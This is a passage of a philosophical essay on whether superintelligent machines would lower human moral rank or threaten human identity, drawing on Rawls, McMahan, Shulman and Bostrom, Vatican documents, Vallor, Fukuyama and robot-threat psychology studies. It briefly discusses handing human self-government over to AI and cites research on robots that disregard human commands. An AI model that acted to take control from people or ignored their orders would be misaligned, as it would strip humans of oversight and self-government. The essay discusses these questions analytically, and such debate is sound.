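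Teslo also asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play, and so far nobody has sought it. Mowshowitz considers every alternative to handover he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, the decision whether to build such a machine will also determine whether people continue to govern themselves, and a few companies are currently making that decision for everyone else.

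## Whether superior minds would lower human moral rank

A pet Labrador does not govern itself. Most people also think that its life counts for less than its owner's, and that they may breed it or put it down, which nobody may do to a person. The fear about moral rank is that humans would come to rank below machines as dogs now rank below humans.

This fear combines three claims:

- Some machines would have moral status, so that their interests or rights would count in their own right.
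- Some machines would have a higher moral status than humans.
- The moral status of humans would fall.

A machine could be superintelligent without lowering human moral rank. If nothing mattered to a program that designed better bridges than any engineer, switching it off would wrong nobody. If some machines did have moral status, it might be equal to ours or to a mouse's. Even if it were higher, ours might not change, just as a girl counts for no less after her brother is born.

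### Points inside a circle

People differ in intelligence and almost every other ability, yet most of us believe they are moral equals. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls tried to explain how both could be true. Some points inside a circle are closer to its centre than others, but all of them are equally inside it. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, defines a range property as the all-or-nothing property of having certain traits within a specific range, where the traits themselves come in degrees. For Rawls, the traits are a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. Anyone who has enough of both is a moral person, and having a greater capacity for either doesn't make someone more of a moral person.

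The philosopher Allen Buchanan applied this idea to people with enhanced minds in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He thinks moral status depends on whether a being can give reasons for what it does and respond to other people's reasons. A man who forgets to feed his neighbour's cat can explain himself, apologise and do better next time, none of which the cat can do. Buchanan argues that a being who was far better at this than we are would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". He adds that we don't rank people morally by these abilities, even though people already differ a great deal in them.

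Suppose we could measure the ability to give and respond to reasons, and a score of 50 is enough to be a person. Ana scores 60 and a conscious machine scores 600. Both are about to suffer an hour of equally bad pain, and we can spare only one of them. Both are over the threshold, so on Buchanan's view their pain counts equally and we might as well toss a coin.

Suppose instead that there is no threshold and moral status rises in proportion to the score. The machine's pain would then count ten times as much as Ana's, so we should spare the machine its hour of pain even if that meant nine hours of the same pain for her. But Ana's neighbour, who scores 66, would also count for 10% more than she does. Very few people would accept that, which is a strong reason to prefer the threshold.

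Even on the view without a threshold, the machine hasn't lowered Ana's own status. Her score is still 60, though she is no longer among the highest-ranking beings on Earth.

### Why the line falls where it does

The threshold needs a justification beyond its welcome results. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, compares it to a moral theory on which being tall is good and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. Such a theory would have to explain why, if height matters so much, someone seven feet tall doesn't rank above someone barely over six feet, and why the line is at six feet and not an inch lower.

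One answer is that any amount of the relevant ability is enough for equal moral status. Arneson replies by imagining a creature that makes only three simple decisions in its life, one every ten years, each to have lunch now. It can set goals for itself, but hardly anyone would call it the moral equal of an adult human.

Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, gives a more promising answer based on "opacity respect". Respecting people, he argues, includes declining to look inside them and grade their abilities. An official at a polling station may check that a woman is old enough to vote, but she would rightly feel insulted if he tested her understanding of the tax system and gave her half a vote. This helps to explain why extra ability shouldn't raise anyone's status. However, it doesn't settle where the threshold should be, just as respect for voters doesn't settle whether the voting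 age should be 16 or 18.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* accepts that any exact line is arbitrary and concludes that crossing it can't make an enormous difference. If a three-year-old child is just above the line and a dolphin is just below it, the child can count for only a little more than the dolphin. An adult could count for vastly more than the dolphin only by also counting for much more than the child. So we must give up either the equality of persons or their great superiority over all other animals, and the paper gives up the superiority.

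Machines that looked down on humans could face the same problem. Suppose they drew a second line, with themselves above it and us below. If the merger scenario had produced people with every degree of enhancement, some would be just above the line and others just below. The machines then couldn't consistently believe that all those above it were equal and all those below counted for far less. But this would help humans little if nobody were in between, since the machines could justify the difference in rank by the size of the gap.

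### Beings above persons

Buchanan's view is also very convenient for humans, because it ranks animals below us and rules out anything ever ranking above us. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a Speaking of Research blog post about animal research, uses the view to offer the same reassurance. It describes aliens called Gorgons, who are more intelligent and more moral than humans, and concludes that they wouldn't experiment on us because all moral agents are equal.

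McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, finds this sort of picture "too congenial to be true". He imagines genetically enhanced "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. Conscious machines raise the same questions.

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our present abilities wouldn't raise anyone's status. But self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged when simpler abilities, which other animals share, became more developed. Further development might produce something new. For example, supra-persons might feel another person's experiences directly while still thinking about them from their own point of view, which would be better for moral decisions than ordinary empathy. Or they might have the kind of free will that people have long believed separates humans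 from animals, but that humans may not have. Anyone who had used free will to rank humans above animals would then have to rank supra-persons above humans.

To show what a higher status might mean, McMahan supposes that we may kill one innocent person only if nothing else would save about a thousand others from being murdered. He thinks we could then be permitted to kill one of us to save just 900 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 of us, or even 2,000.

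These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live much longer and are capable of much greater well-being. A doctor who can save only one patient might choose a woman of twenty over a woman of ninety because the younger woman has more to lose, without thinking that she has a higher moral status. McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing, but they do show that a higher status is conceivable and that we should be suspicious of our wish for it to be impossible.

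The philosopher David DeGrazia has argued that beings with superior minds would have as much reason to rank themselves above us as we have to rank ourselves above animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, points out that this argument presupposes that persons are not all moral equals. DeGrazia's comparison is therefore a serious problem for someone who thinks humans outrank dogs simply because humans are cleverer, but not for someone who thinks it is because humans can answer for what they do, since humans could still do that if superior beings existed.

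If beings above persons existed, humans could lose something even though their own status stayed the same. This is the most plausible sense in which human status could "fall". *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a possible "metaharm", an increase in the range of circumstances in which it is permissible to harm you. In McMahan's example, killing Ana to save 900 people could not be justified, but killing her to save 900 supra-persons might be.

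The same article considers a milder loss. Adults run elections in which children can't vote, and superior beings might think they had a similar right to set up institutions too complicated for humans. But adults don't believe children's lives count for less. Humans could therefore lose their political say without losing moral status, so a threshold that guaranteed their equality wouldn't guarantee their self-government.

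Nicholas Agar, who opposed radical enhancement, concluded that it would be wrong to create beings with a higher status than ours. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) agrees that such beings may be possible but disputes that creating them must be wrong. They might cure diseases that would have killed millions of us. Most people might then gain more from their creation than they lost, but that wouldn't compensate anyone killed as a result of it.

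### Equal rank and unequal claims

Machines might also have stronger claims than humans without having a higher rank. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) describes DeGrazia's Interests Model, on which every being that can feel has the same moral status, but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests. On this model, we should usually save a human before a dog, but only because the human has more at stake. Peter Singer holds a similar view. As Arneson explains it, a rat's toothache matters as much as a child's if it hurts as much.

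On this view, human pain is not less important because humans are less intelligent, but the interests of beings with more at stake could still outweigh human interests. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. It distinguishes this from a "super-patient", whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status.

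They think super-beneficiaries are the more likely of the two. A digital mind could feel pleasures more intense than any human's, or live through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. It might also need very little energy to stay alive. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. If energy were scarce and every month of life counted equally, the digital minds would have a stronger claim to it than the human.

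The number of machines could matter even more, because people can copy software quickly. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income and treats conscious machines as equals. If billions of new machines qualified, an equal payment might soon be too small to feed a human, and the machines could outvote humans in every election.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse a single being whose claims outweigh a human's with a large group whose combined claims do. The distinction matters because humans who were merely outnumbered would lose influence, and perhaps their livelihoods, but not their moral rank. Similarly, a villager whose village grows into a city has a much smaller share of the vote, but her vote still counts as much as anyone else's.

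Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 0.01% to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries. They don't conclude that humans should give everything up. Someone who cares only about total well-being would find the third option almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it nearly as good as having everything themselves, because advanced machines could make the world so much richer. If they made it a million times richer, 0.01% would be a hundred times the world's total wealth today.

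The compromise is attractive if it lasts, but Shulman and Bostrom admit that making it last is the harder problem. They suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold it, but ask whether it would be wrong to design a mind to consent. Habermas raised much the same worry about parents who choose their children's genes, and here humans would be in the parents' position. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that limits on copying needn't be unfair to machines. Governments would surely limit human reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a reactor.

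### Bernard Williams's visitors

So far the question has been how an impartial judge would rank humans and machines. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006, Bernard Williams denied that we have to answer as impartial judges. He argued that humans matter to *us*, if not to the universe, and that this is enough to make "she's a human being" a good reason to help someone.

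Williams imagined visitors from space who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They offer to manage us for our own good, which would mean painlessly removing our prejudices and as much of our culture as they found necessary. Williams asked whether opponents of speciesism should join the visitors on principle. He thought the only question left would be which side you are on.

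The lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* make clear that Williams thought animals' suffering matters, though less than humans', so he wasn't excusing cruelty.

Singer replied that people have asked Williams's question before, in wars and in racial and religious conflicts, often to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor. A white South African who opposed apartheid was on the right side because apartheid was unjust, even if her neighbours thought her disloyal. Singer thinks that if we reject loyalty to a race as a reason to ignore others' interests, we should reject loyalty to a species as well.

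Williams anticipated the comparison with racism. He argued that racists seldom treat "he's white" as a reason in itself and usually claim that other races are stupid or dangerous, whereas "she's human" needs no such support. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends him against Singer and Julian Savulescu, who objects that Williams underestimates how similar the two prejudices are. Savulescu has a point, since some racists simply prefer their own race and feel no need to justify it.

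Relying on loyalty has another problem, which matters more if the visitors are machines. If humans may favour humans because they are human, machines may presumably favour machines because they are machines. Loyalty would then permit the stronger side to do whatever it accuses the weaker side of wanting to do. Arneson adds that being allowed to favour your own species doesn't oblige you to. A Martian who could save either ten ordinary humans or one Martian with dementia would surely be allowed to save the humans.

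Still, people can refuse the visitors' offer without appealing to a higher rank or to loyalty alone. The citizens of a small, badly run country may resist annexation by a well-run empire just because they think the country is theirs to run. They needn't think they are better than the empire's citizens or that their interests count for more. Singer could accept this as long as they didn't use their independence to abuse others. But if humans were torturing conscious machines and the visitors came to stop it, a decent person would help the visitors.

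### Whether rank belongs to identity

Unlike the other candidates for F, moral rank depends on a being's other traits, such as its ability to feel pain or keep a promise. Ana would keep those abilities in a world of superior machines, so she would also keep whatever rank they give her. She would lose that rank only if she lost the abilities, or if people discovered that the abilities had never mattered as much as they believed.

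Whether humans have the highest moral rank depends on what other beings exist, so having that rank can't be part of what a human is. The same is true of being the only beings who reason.

Rank can be part of a person's self-conception, though. When French revolutionaries abolished noble titles in 1790, a marquis kept his memories, abilities and friends. If he had valued himself mainly as a marquis, he still lost something that mattered to him, and he may have felt he no longer knew who he was. People who value themselves as the highest beings on Earth could feel the same way if superior machines appeared. But the marquis had no right to keep his title merely because losing it hurt, and the other villagers were better off once he was their equal.

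Dodos had never lived with humans when Dutch sailors landed on Mauritius in 1598. The sailors' arrival didn't change what kind of bird a dodo was or how much its suffering mattered, but the sailors and the animals they brought wiped out the species within a century. Humans could similarly keep their nature and their true moral status and still be in great danger if superintelligent machines didn't care about that status.

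## Humanisms that rest identity on something other than intellect

People who value themselves as the cleverest beings on Earth could protect themselves by valuing something that doesn't depend on a ranking. The marquis who lost his title in 1790, for example, would have coped better if he had thought of himself mainly as a father. Christian writers propose the capacity for love, Shannon Vallor proposes the work of making ourselves, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposes a combination of traits that nobody can separate.

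None of these accounts of human identity is much use if it leaves out newborns or people with advanced dementia. It also matters whether someone with no religious beliefs could accept the account, and whether a machine might one day fit it.

### A gift and a task

The Vatican published two long documents on this subject in 2026. In March, the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Church, released the first, *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?").

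The Commission describes a person's identity as both a gift and a task. The gift is being a person at all, which nobody earns. The Commission holds that everyone has infinite dignity because God wills and loves each human being. The task is to make something of the gift through one's own choices and relationships. The Commission compares this to sewing a suit to fit yourself instead of putting on a ready-made uniform.

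A son who becomes a lawyer only because his family expects it has let others decide who he is. But the Commission denies that he can make himself into anything he likes without regard to the body, family and native language he didn't choose.

The Commission thinks transhumanists forget that part of identity is given. It accuses them of an uncritical faith in progress and calls their search for immortality through technology naive and arrogant. It sees posthumanism, in the strict sense, as a form of escapism whose proponents begin by devaluing human beings and doubt that any human form is worth preserving.

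These descriptions fit some of the people concerned, such as Moravec, but not others. Bostrom is a transhumanist, but he is not uncritical of technology and is best known for warning that it could destroy humanity. Hayles's acceptance of death and dependence is close to what the Commission recommends.

The idea of a gift also leaves unclear how much people may alter what they receive. Someone who gives her daughter a house doesn't usually mind if the daughter knocks down a wall. The Commission applies its principle to sex as well as to technology, and counts accepting one's body as male or female among the greatest cultural challenges to personal identity. Many people who dislike the idea of uploading would reject applying the principle to sex, and nearly everyone accepts some changes to the body, such as hip replacements. The Commission can decide which changes are acceptable because it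 believes God made human nature for a purpose, but a person without that belief needs another way to decide.

Superintelligence is much less of a problem for this view. The Commission begins from Psalm 8, which places humans "a little lower than the angels", so the view already allowed for minds greater than ours. A woman who believes she is a daughter of God has no reason to think that a clever machine makes her less of one. The Commission adds that nobody should feel "superfluous", because God has a plan for everyone. That might comfort someone who has lost her job to automation, though it wouldn't replace her income.

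The Commission sometimes appeals to human uniqueness, as when it writes that humans are the only creatures on Earth who know they are finite. That could become false if a conscious machine understood that someone might switch it off. But the Commission doesn't need the claim, because a person has to come to terms with her own death whether or not anything else does.

### The value of limits

The second document is Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), an encyclical, or letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching. Leo warns against treating intelligence as the measure of everything else in a person. He finds the essence of humanity in the capacity for relationship and love, which he thinks AI systems lack. His reason, quoted in *What Do You Say AI Am?* by the Italian law professors Vanoni and Vimercati, is that these systems have no experiences, so they don't know "from within"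 what love, friendship or responsibility mean.

Leo also defends human limits, writing that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them", and that suffering and failure can make people wiser and help them feel close to others and to God. For example, a man who breaks his leg and has to let his neighbours cook for him may get to know them for the first time.

The word "often" is important, because many limits teach people nothing that justifies the harm they do. Nobody who lived through the polio epidemics campaigned to bring the disease back. Leo isn't asking for anything like that. He says technology can heal, so he needs a way to tell which limits are worth keeping.

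His emphasis on love suggests a test of whether people could still love and look after one another once a limit was removed. Removing cataracts passes easily. An upgrade that made a woman find her old friends unbearably dull, as Agar feared radical enhancement might, would fail.

According to Vanoni and Vimercati, transhumanists promise to raise people up through less body, less limitation and less dependence, while Leo promises more relation and more love. This contrast is unfair to transhumanists, because removing a limitation can also give people more time with those they love. An anaesthetic removes pain, but it also lets a surgeon give a patient another twenty years with her family. Bostrom's *Transhumanism* mentions anaesthesia and antibiotics, which few Christians regret, as technologies that have already changed how people see the human condition.

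Leo's more serious worry is that people who see human limits as defects may conclude that some lives are worth less than others. They might then justify "necessary sacrifices" by the weakest for the good of the species. That conclusion isn't inevitable, since a doctor can try to cure deafness without thinking that deaf people matter less. But governments in several countries acted on it in the twentieth century, when they sterilised disabled people in the name of improving the population.

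### More than human, or more fully human

Leo keeps the phrase "more than human", but he uses it to mean transformation by God's grace, not by technology. Some Christians want both kinds of transformation. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist response to the encyclical, praises Leo for asking what technology will do for the least fortunate, and agrees that people go beyond themselves through faith, hope and love, not by escaping their humanity. However, it describes his Christian humanism as a Renaissance philosophy that may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age, and proposes combining it with the best of secular transhumanism.

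The response is hard to assess because it doesn't name a tool that Leo lacks or an enhancement that he should accept. A reader asked why Christian transhumanists don't speak of becoming "more fully human", since "more than human" suggests that God's creating humans wasn't enough. If both sides want people to love better, they may disagree only about whether devices can help. An implant that let a paralysed woman talk to her children would surely help, and nothing in Leo's defence of limits obviously rules it out. Uploading would divide them much more sharply, because Leo insists that nothing may replace or surpass humanity.

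Other Christians object that Leo treats humanity as already complete. They draw on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who thought evolution was moving towards greater consciousness and a final state he called the Omega Point. *Transhumanism and Catholic Social Teaching* (Jenkins, 2025) uses Teilhard's work to argue that theology can be open to development influenced by technology, and evaluates transhumanism critically. An article in the *National Catholic Reporter* contrasts Leo's question of how we can use technology while remaining human, which presupposes a fixed human essence, with Teilhard's question of what humans are becoming through technology.

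Evolutionary biology supports neither a fixed essence nor the Omega Point. Teilhard and Leo are also closer than the contrast between them suggests. By the article's own account, Teilhard wanted humanity to develop towards greater love, not just greater complexity, so he too had a fixed standard, much the same as Leo's. They differ over how much else about humans may change.

### Whether this view needs God

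The Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt welcomes the encyclical but denies that human uniqueness needs a theological foundation. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, he describes a robot half marathon in Beijing, where the crowd cheered a winner that showed no sweat, pride or exhaustion. People admire a runner partly for continuing when she wanted to stop, and nobody has to believe in God to see that this was missing from the robot's win.

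An atheist can likewise think that loving her children is more central to who she is than being good at mathematics. She can even accept a version of the idea of a gift, since she didn't bring herself into existence, and other people fed her and taught her to speak before she could do anything for them.

If being human means having the capacity for relationship, people who can't love anyone back are a difficult case. A baby with brain damage so severe that she will never recognise another person, for example, seems to lack that capacity. The International Theological Commission answers that her dignity is a gift that nobody can take back, and that free choices affect only how fully a person expresses it. In its view, what counts is God's love for her, which doesn't depend on what she can do.

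A non-believer can say something similar about human love. A son who visits his mother after dementia has erased her memory of him still has a relationship with her, although she can no longer do her part. But a baby abandoned by her parents may not have anyone who loves her yet, whereas God's love would include her. An atheist would have to say that she is one of us because her parents were human, or that she matters because she can suffer. Both are good answers, but the first relies on species membership rather than love, and the second applies equally to a puppy. So love can be central to most people's identity without theology, but the claim that it defines every human being does seem to need God.

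The Commission also argues that dependence is part of every human life and that disability can be an inescapable part of a person's identity. Many deaf people who grew up using sign language would say this of their deafness. A man who lost his sight last year might not say it of his blindness, and he could want his sight back without devaluing anybody. The Commission admits that the subject needs much more thought.

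### Making ourselves

In the 1930s, the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset started instead from the idea that human beings have to decide what to be and then work at it, and that they can fail. A stone doesn't have to do anything to be a stone, and a tiger can't stop being a tiger. He called this human self-making "autofabrication", and Vallor took up the idea in her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*.

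Vallor doesn't think there is a fixed blueprint of the human that we must protect from machines. She also rejects Enlightenment individualism, so she sees self-making as something people do together. For example, a girl deciding what sort of person to be thinks in a language that others taught her, and has friends who will tell her when she is fooling herself.

In Sigal Samuel's Vox interview *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), Vallor admits that humanists were wrong to deny that other living things could have feelings, intelligence or moral standing. But she thinks people go too far when they conclude that caring about humans in particular is a prejudice. She sees contempt for humanity as a symptom of a society whose people are tired and lonely and have lost faith in one another.

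That may explain the mood, but lonely people can still be right that humans are driving other species extinct. Ortega's idea gives Vallor a better reply to them. If humans are unfinished, their bad record is a reason to behave differently rather than disappear.

Self-making also explains why Vallor objected, in Noema, to calling machines that solve problems quickly "superhuman". A machine might plan a woman's life better than she could, but it couldn't decide for her that she wanted that life, because then the decision wouldn't be hers.

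However, transhumanists can also draw on Ortega. If there is no blueprint for humans, it is hard to see why we shouldn't remake ourselves with brain chips. Ortega himself considered technology part of how humans make themselves, and Vallor isn't against technology. Samuel introduces the interview by listing several transhumanist hopes, including brain chips and AI that tells us how to make moral decisions more objectively. Ortega's idea is a good argument against depending on AI, but a weak one against merging with it. A woman who chose a chip for her own reasons could be making herself, but if she let an AI settle what she should value, the AI would be doing that for her. Even Habermas objected mainly to changes that parents would choose for their children.

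None of this requires theology. The Commission objects to people who dream of creating themselves, but Ortega also thought that we make ourselves out of circumstances we didn't choose, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

Ortega's view accounts less well than the Commission's for people who can't choose. A man with advanced dementia can no longer decide what to be. Vallor might say that he belongs to a community that is making itself, and that when a town decides how to care for him, it also decides something about what it is to be human. This is true, but it makes him someone others decide about, and doesn't show that he is human in the way they are.

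A program that rewrote its own code would remake itself more thoroughly than any person can. But if it only got better at pursuing a goal that engineers had given it, it would have changed its methods and not its aim. A machine that asked itself what it ought to want, and might get the answer wrong, would come much closer to Ortega's description. Humans would then not be the only beings that have to make themselves, though they would still have to do so.

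### Fukuyama's Factor X

Fukuyama worried about biotechnology, and he thought there was something to protect. In *Our Posthuman Future*, he discusses Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a government breeds people in separate castes and keeps them content. He observes that students who get top marks for essays on the novel usually write that its people are healthy and happy but have ceased to be human. They no longer struggle, love, have families or face difficult moral choices.

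To say what such people have lost, Fukuyama imagines taking away everything about a person that could have been different, such as her looks, wealth and talents. He thinks an essential human quality would remain, which he calls Factor X, and that it entitles her to a basic level of respect. Factor X is reason, language, moral choice and emotion working together in a human being, and he thinks we would lose it if we tried to reduce it to any one of them.

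In *Transhumanism*, a short essay for Foreign Policy, Fukuyama adds that humans are products of a long evolution and much more than the sum of their parts. Our good traits are bound up with our bad ones. Without aggression, he argues, we couldn't defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would never feel love. An engineer who removed jealousy might therefore remove love too.

This is a sensible warning, but it doesn't show that there is a Factor X. *All Too Human*, the *In These Times* review of the book, argues that the warning undermines Fukuyama's fears, because if the genome is so complex and fragile, genetic engineers will never get very far with traits like memory or competitiveness. Fukuyama could reply that people can ruin things they don't know how to improve, as settlers did when they released rabbits in Australia. But a superintelligence might understand the genome far better than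 any human engineer. That would weaken his case for caution, and he would need to explain why a successful change was still wrong.

Fukuyama refuses to say which ingredients of Factor X matter or how much of each, so we can't tell which changes would destroy it. Curing jealousy might destroy it, or people might lose half their emotions and still have it. A conservationist who says that a forest is more than its trees can still tell us what happens when the wolves die out. Without a similar account from Fukuyama, "Factor X" is only a name for whatever makes us human.

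Fukuyama also uses Factor X to defend equality, arguing that equal rights rest on a shared human essence that matters far more than differences in beauty or even intelligence. Bostrom disputes his claim that enhancement would threaten those rights. If Fukuyama is right that intelligence matters so little among humans, people living beside superintelligent machines would keep Factor X. They would be in more danger if machines ran their lives, because they might come to resemble the contented castes in Huxley's *Brave New World*. Even then, they would be human, though their lives would be much more limited than they could have been.

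Fukuyama bases Factor X on evolution and not on God, which disappointed a reviewer in The Christian Century. The reviewer agreed that rights need an account of human nature but found his list thin, and asked what had become of faith, hope and love. Fukuyama could probably include love among the emotions. Newborns are a harder problem, because they can't yet talk or make moral choices. He can say that they belong to a species whose members normally develop these abilities, but then their rights depend on belonging to the species, and Factor X adds nothing.

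A machine could never have Factor X, Fukuyama's term for the essential human quality, if having it requires a human evolutionary history. But this makes human identity secure only by definition. If a conscious machine could reason, talk, make moral choices and feel a full range of emotions, Fukuyama would have to say that it still lacked Factor X, and he couldn't say what was missing.

### Whether a machine could love

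Love is more interesting, because we have some idea of what would count as a machine loving someone. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, quoted in the University of Toronto's *AI in the friend zone*, thinks a genuine relationship needs two conscious moral agents who recognise each other as worthy of concern and care. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius defines an ideal friendship as a close, enjoyable relationship between people who share activities and care about each other for their own sake.

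On either account, a chatbot that feels nothing is not a friend to the person who confides in it, even if she feels better afterwards. But nothing in either account, except Tiberius's word "people", excludes a conscious machine that really cared about her. Leo's remark that AI systems have no experiences may be true of all present systems, but it may not hold for every machine that anyone might build.

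If machines could love, they might also be better at it than we are. A machine could be endlessly patient, remember every birthday and never be in a bad mood. Basing human identity on love instead of intellect can therefore seem to leave us still competing with machines.

An advantage of resting identity on love is that a machine's skill at loving, or another person's, doesn't make anyone's own love pointless, because people don't love in order to win. A girl whose father is sometimes grumpy doesn't want to exchange him for a more loving one, because she loves him in particular, not whoever gives the most affection. A mathematician who cares only about having the proof may not mind who finds it, but a mother who wants to comfort her son would not be satisfied to learn that something else had comforted him more efficiently.

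### If people stopped needing one another

Relationships could still suffer if people had less reason to form them. The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, the text of a short talk, that advanced AI will erode people's dependence on one another. He expects the greatest effects to come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well", and thinks it is a mistake to picture AI as an alien species that threatens our survival. He calls his story speculative and warns listeners not to expect much rigour, though he says he believes it.

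Needing help can bring people together. A widower who can't cook gets talking to the woman next door. A student who doesn't understand the lecture asks the person beside her, and ten years later they are godparents to each other's children. If a machine had cooked the dinner and explained the lecture, they would all have got the help they wanted without meeting. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to compete with humans even as companions, in which case people might not seek each other out for company either.

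Someone who prefers human friends can't solve this alone. When most people in a village start driving to the supermarket, the village shop closes, and those who liked it lose it too. Likewise, someone eager to see his friends may find them happily talking to their machines.

This is especially awkward for Leo, who values limits partly because they bring people together. A superintelligence could remove many of those limits without altering anyone's body or brain. The Commission quotes the Second Vatican Council's teaching that people can't fully find themselves except by making a sincere gift of themselves. It is hard to give yourself to people who have everything they need. A father whose daughter takes every problem to an AI may love her as much as ever but have very little he can do for her.

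People love one another even when they don't need help, which makes Williams's argument much weaker. Grandparents adore babies who are of no practical use to them. Rich people can pay for nearly everything their friends might do for them, and they still have friends. If Tiberius is right that the best friendships are good for their own sake, people who no longer need each other's help might have more time for such friendships.

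Rich people are an imperfect guide, though. They were once helpless children, and many learned to care about others in families whose members had to rely on one another. Their friends may also still need things from them. Nobody knows whether children would learn to love as well if machines had met their needs from birth. Williams gives a reason to worry that they wouldn't, but little evidence.

Some needs are also for a particular person, so no machine can meet them. A woman who has quarrelled with her brother can ask an AI what to say to him, and its advice may be better than any friend's. But she wants him to forgive her, and only he can do that.

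## Whether people feel their identity threatened

A woman may know that no machine could forgive her in her brother's place and still feel that clever machines make her less of a person. Even if an argument can show that the feeling is mistaken, finding out how many people have it requires evidence. Psychologists have studied the question for more than a decade, first with robots and later with chatbots. A survey in autumn 2026 added answers from young mathematicians, whose own work AI had begun to do.

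### Two kinds of threat

Much of this research starts from social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. According to the theory, people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others and to be clearly distinct from them. For example, a New Zealander who likes Australians may still bristle at being taken for one, and start listing the differences between the two countries.

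Humanity can be a group in this sense if there is something to compare it with. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, argue that robots now provide that comparison. They compare a robot that could pass for human to an impostor, such as someone who claims to be vegetarian but eats meat. Groups often treat impostors harshly because they blur the line between members and outsiders.

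Psychologists distinguish two kinds of threat that can make people fear another group. A realistic threat is a threat to jobs, safety or resources. An identity threat, which some researchers call symbolic, is a threat to the group's uniqueness or values. If a factory hires workers from abroad, a local man might fear for his wages, or fear that nobody will speak the town's dialect in twenty years.

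Social identity theory makes no obvious prediction about superintelligence. Another group can threaten our sense of identity by being too similar to us or by outperforming us. A superintelligence would outperform humans but might be nothing like them.

### Robots that look human and robots that win

Some experiments varied only how robots look, so they provide little evidence about intellect. In the first of two such studies, Ferrari and colleagues showed each of 182 people in Italy photographs of one kind of robot. Some saw mechanical robots, such as a four-legged machine used at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Others saw humanoids, which walk on two legs but are obviously machines, and the rest saw androids, which engineers build to look just like people. Participants then rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was that the robot seemed to lessen the value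 of human existence, and another was that it would soon control humans.

The average threat rating was 2.2 for mechanical robots, 2.6 for humanoids and 3.2 for androids. The difference between androids and mechanical robots is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment. The androids' human appearance explained why participants found them more threatening. Participants also credited the androids with more of a mind, but this didn't explain the difference in threat.

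In a second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three kinds of robot. They thought androids blurred the boundary between humans and machines the most, which partly explained why they expected androids to do the most damage.

People found androids more threatening than other robots, but not very threatening. Androids averaged 3.2 for damage in the first study and 4.2 in the second, on scales where 4 means "neither agree nor disagree". The four statements also mix fears about identity with fears about control and misuse, as Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge.

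In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) tested robots' ability as well as their looks, and measured the two kinds of threat separately. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android modelled on its engineer, or NAO, a humanoid that clearly looks like a machine. Some viewers heard that the new robots could beat humans at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while others heard only that the robots could do these things.

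Viewers then rated five statements about realistic threat and five about identity threat, including "Technological advancements in the area of robotics are threatening to human uniqueness." Among those who saw the android, hearing that robots could beat humans raised the average identity threat rating from 3.9 to 4.6. Among those who saw NAO, it made no significant difference, and the average was about 3.7 either way. Ratings of realistic threat followed the same pattern. The effect was small, since the interaction between looks and ability accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

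The researchers had expected superior ability to matter by itself, but it didn't. This counts against the view that being outperformed threatens people's sense of identity. But the test was weak, because every viewer heard that the robots could play chess, and many probably knew that computers already played it better than any human. They may have assumed that the robots were superior without the narrator saying so.

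People who reported more of one threat also tended to report more of the other, with a correlation of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation. So it is hard to tell whether someone who agrees that robots threaten human uniqueness is thinking about uniqueness or is just worried about robots.

The same difficulty affects a later experiment on robots that make their own decisions. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed some Americans a video of robots that could disregard human commands, and others a video of robots that could only follow them. The first group rated robots in general as a greater threat, both realistic and to identity, and opposed robotics research more strongly. Realistic threat often explained more of this opposition than identity threat did. A robot that ignores orders is plainly dangerous, so some viewers may have been thinking of their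 safety even when they answered the questions about identity.

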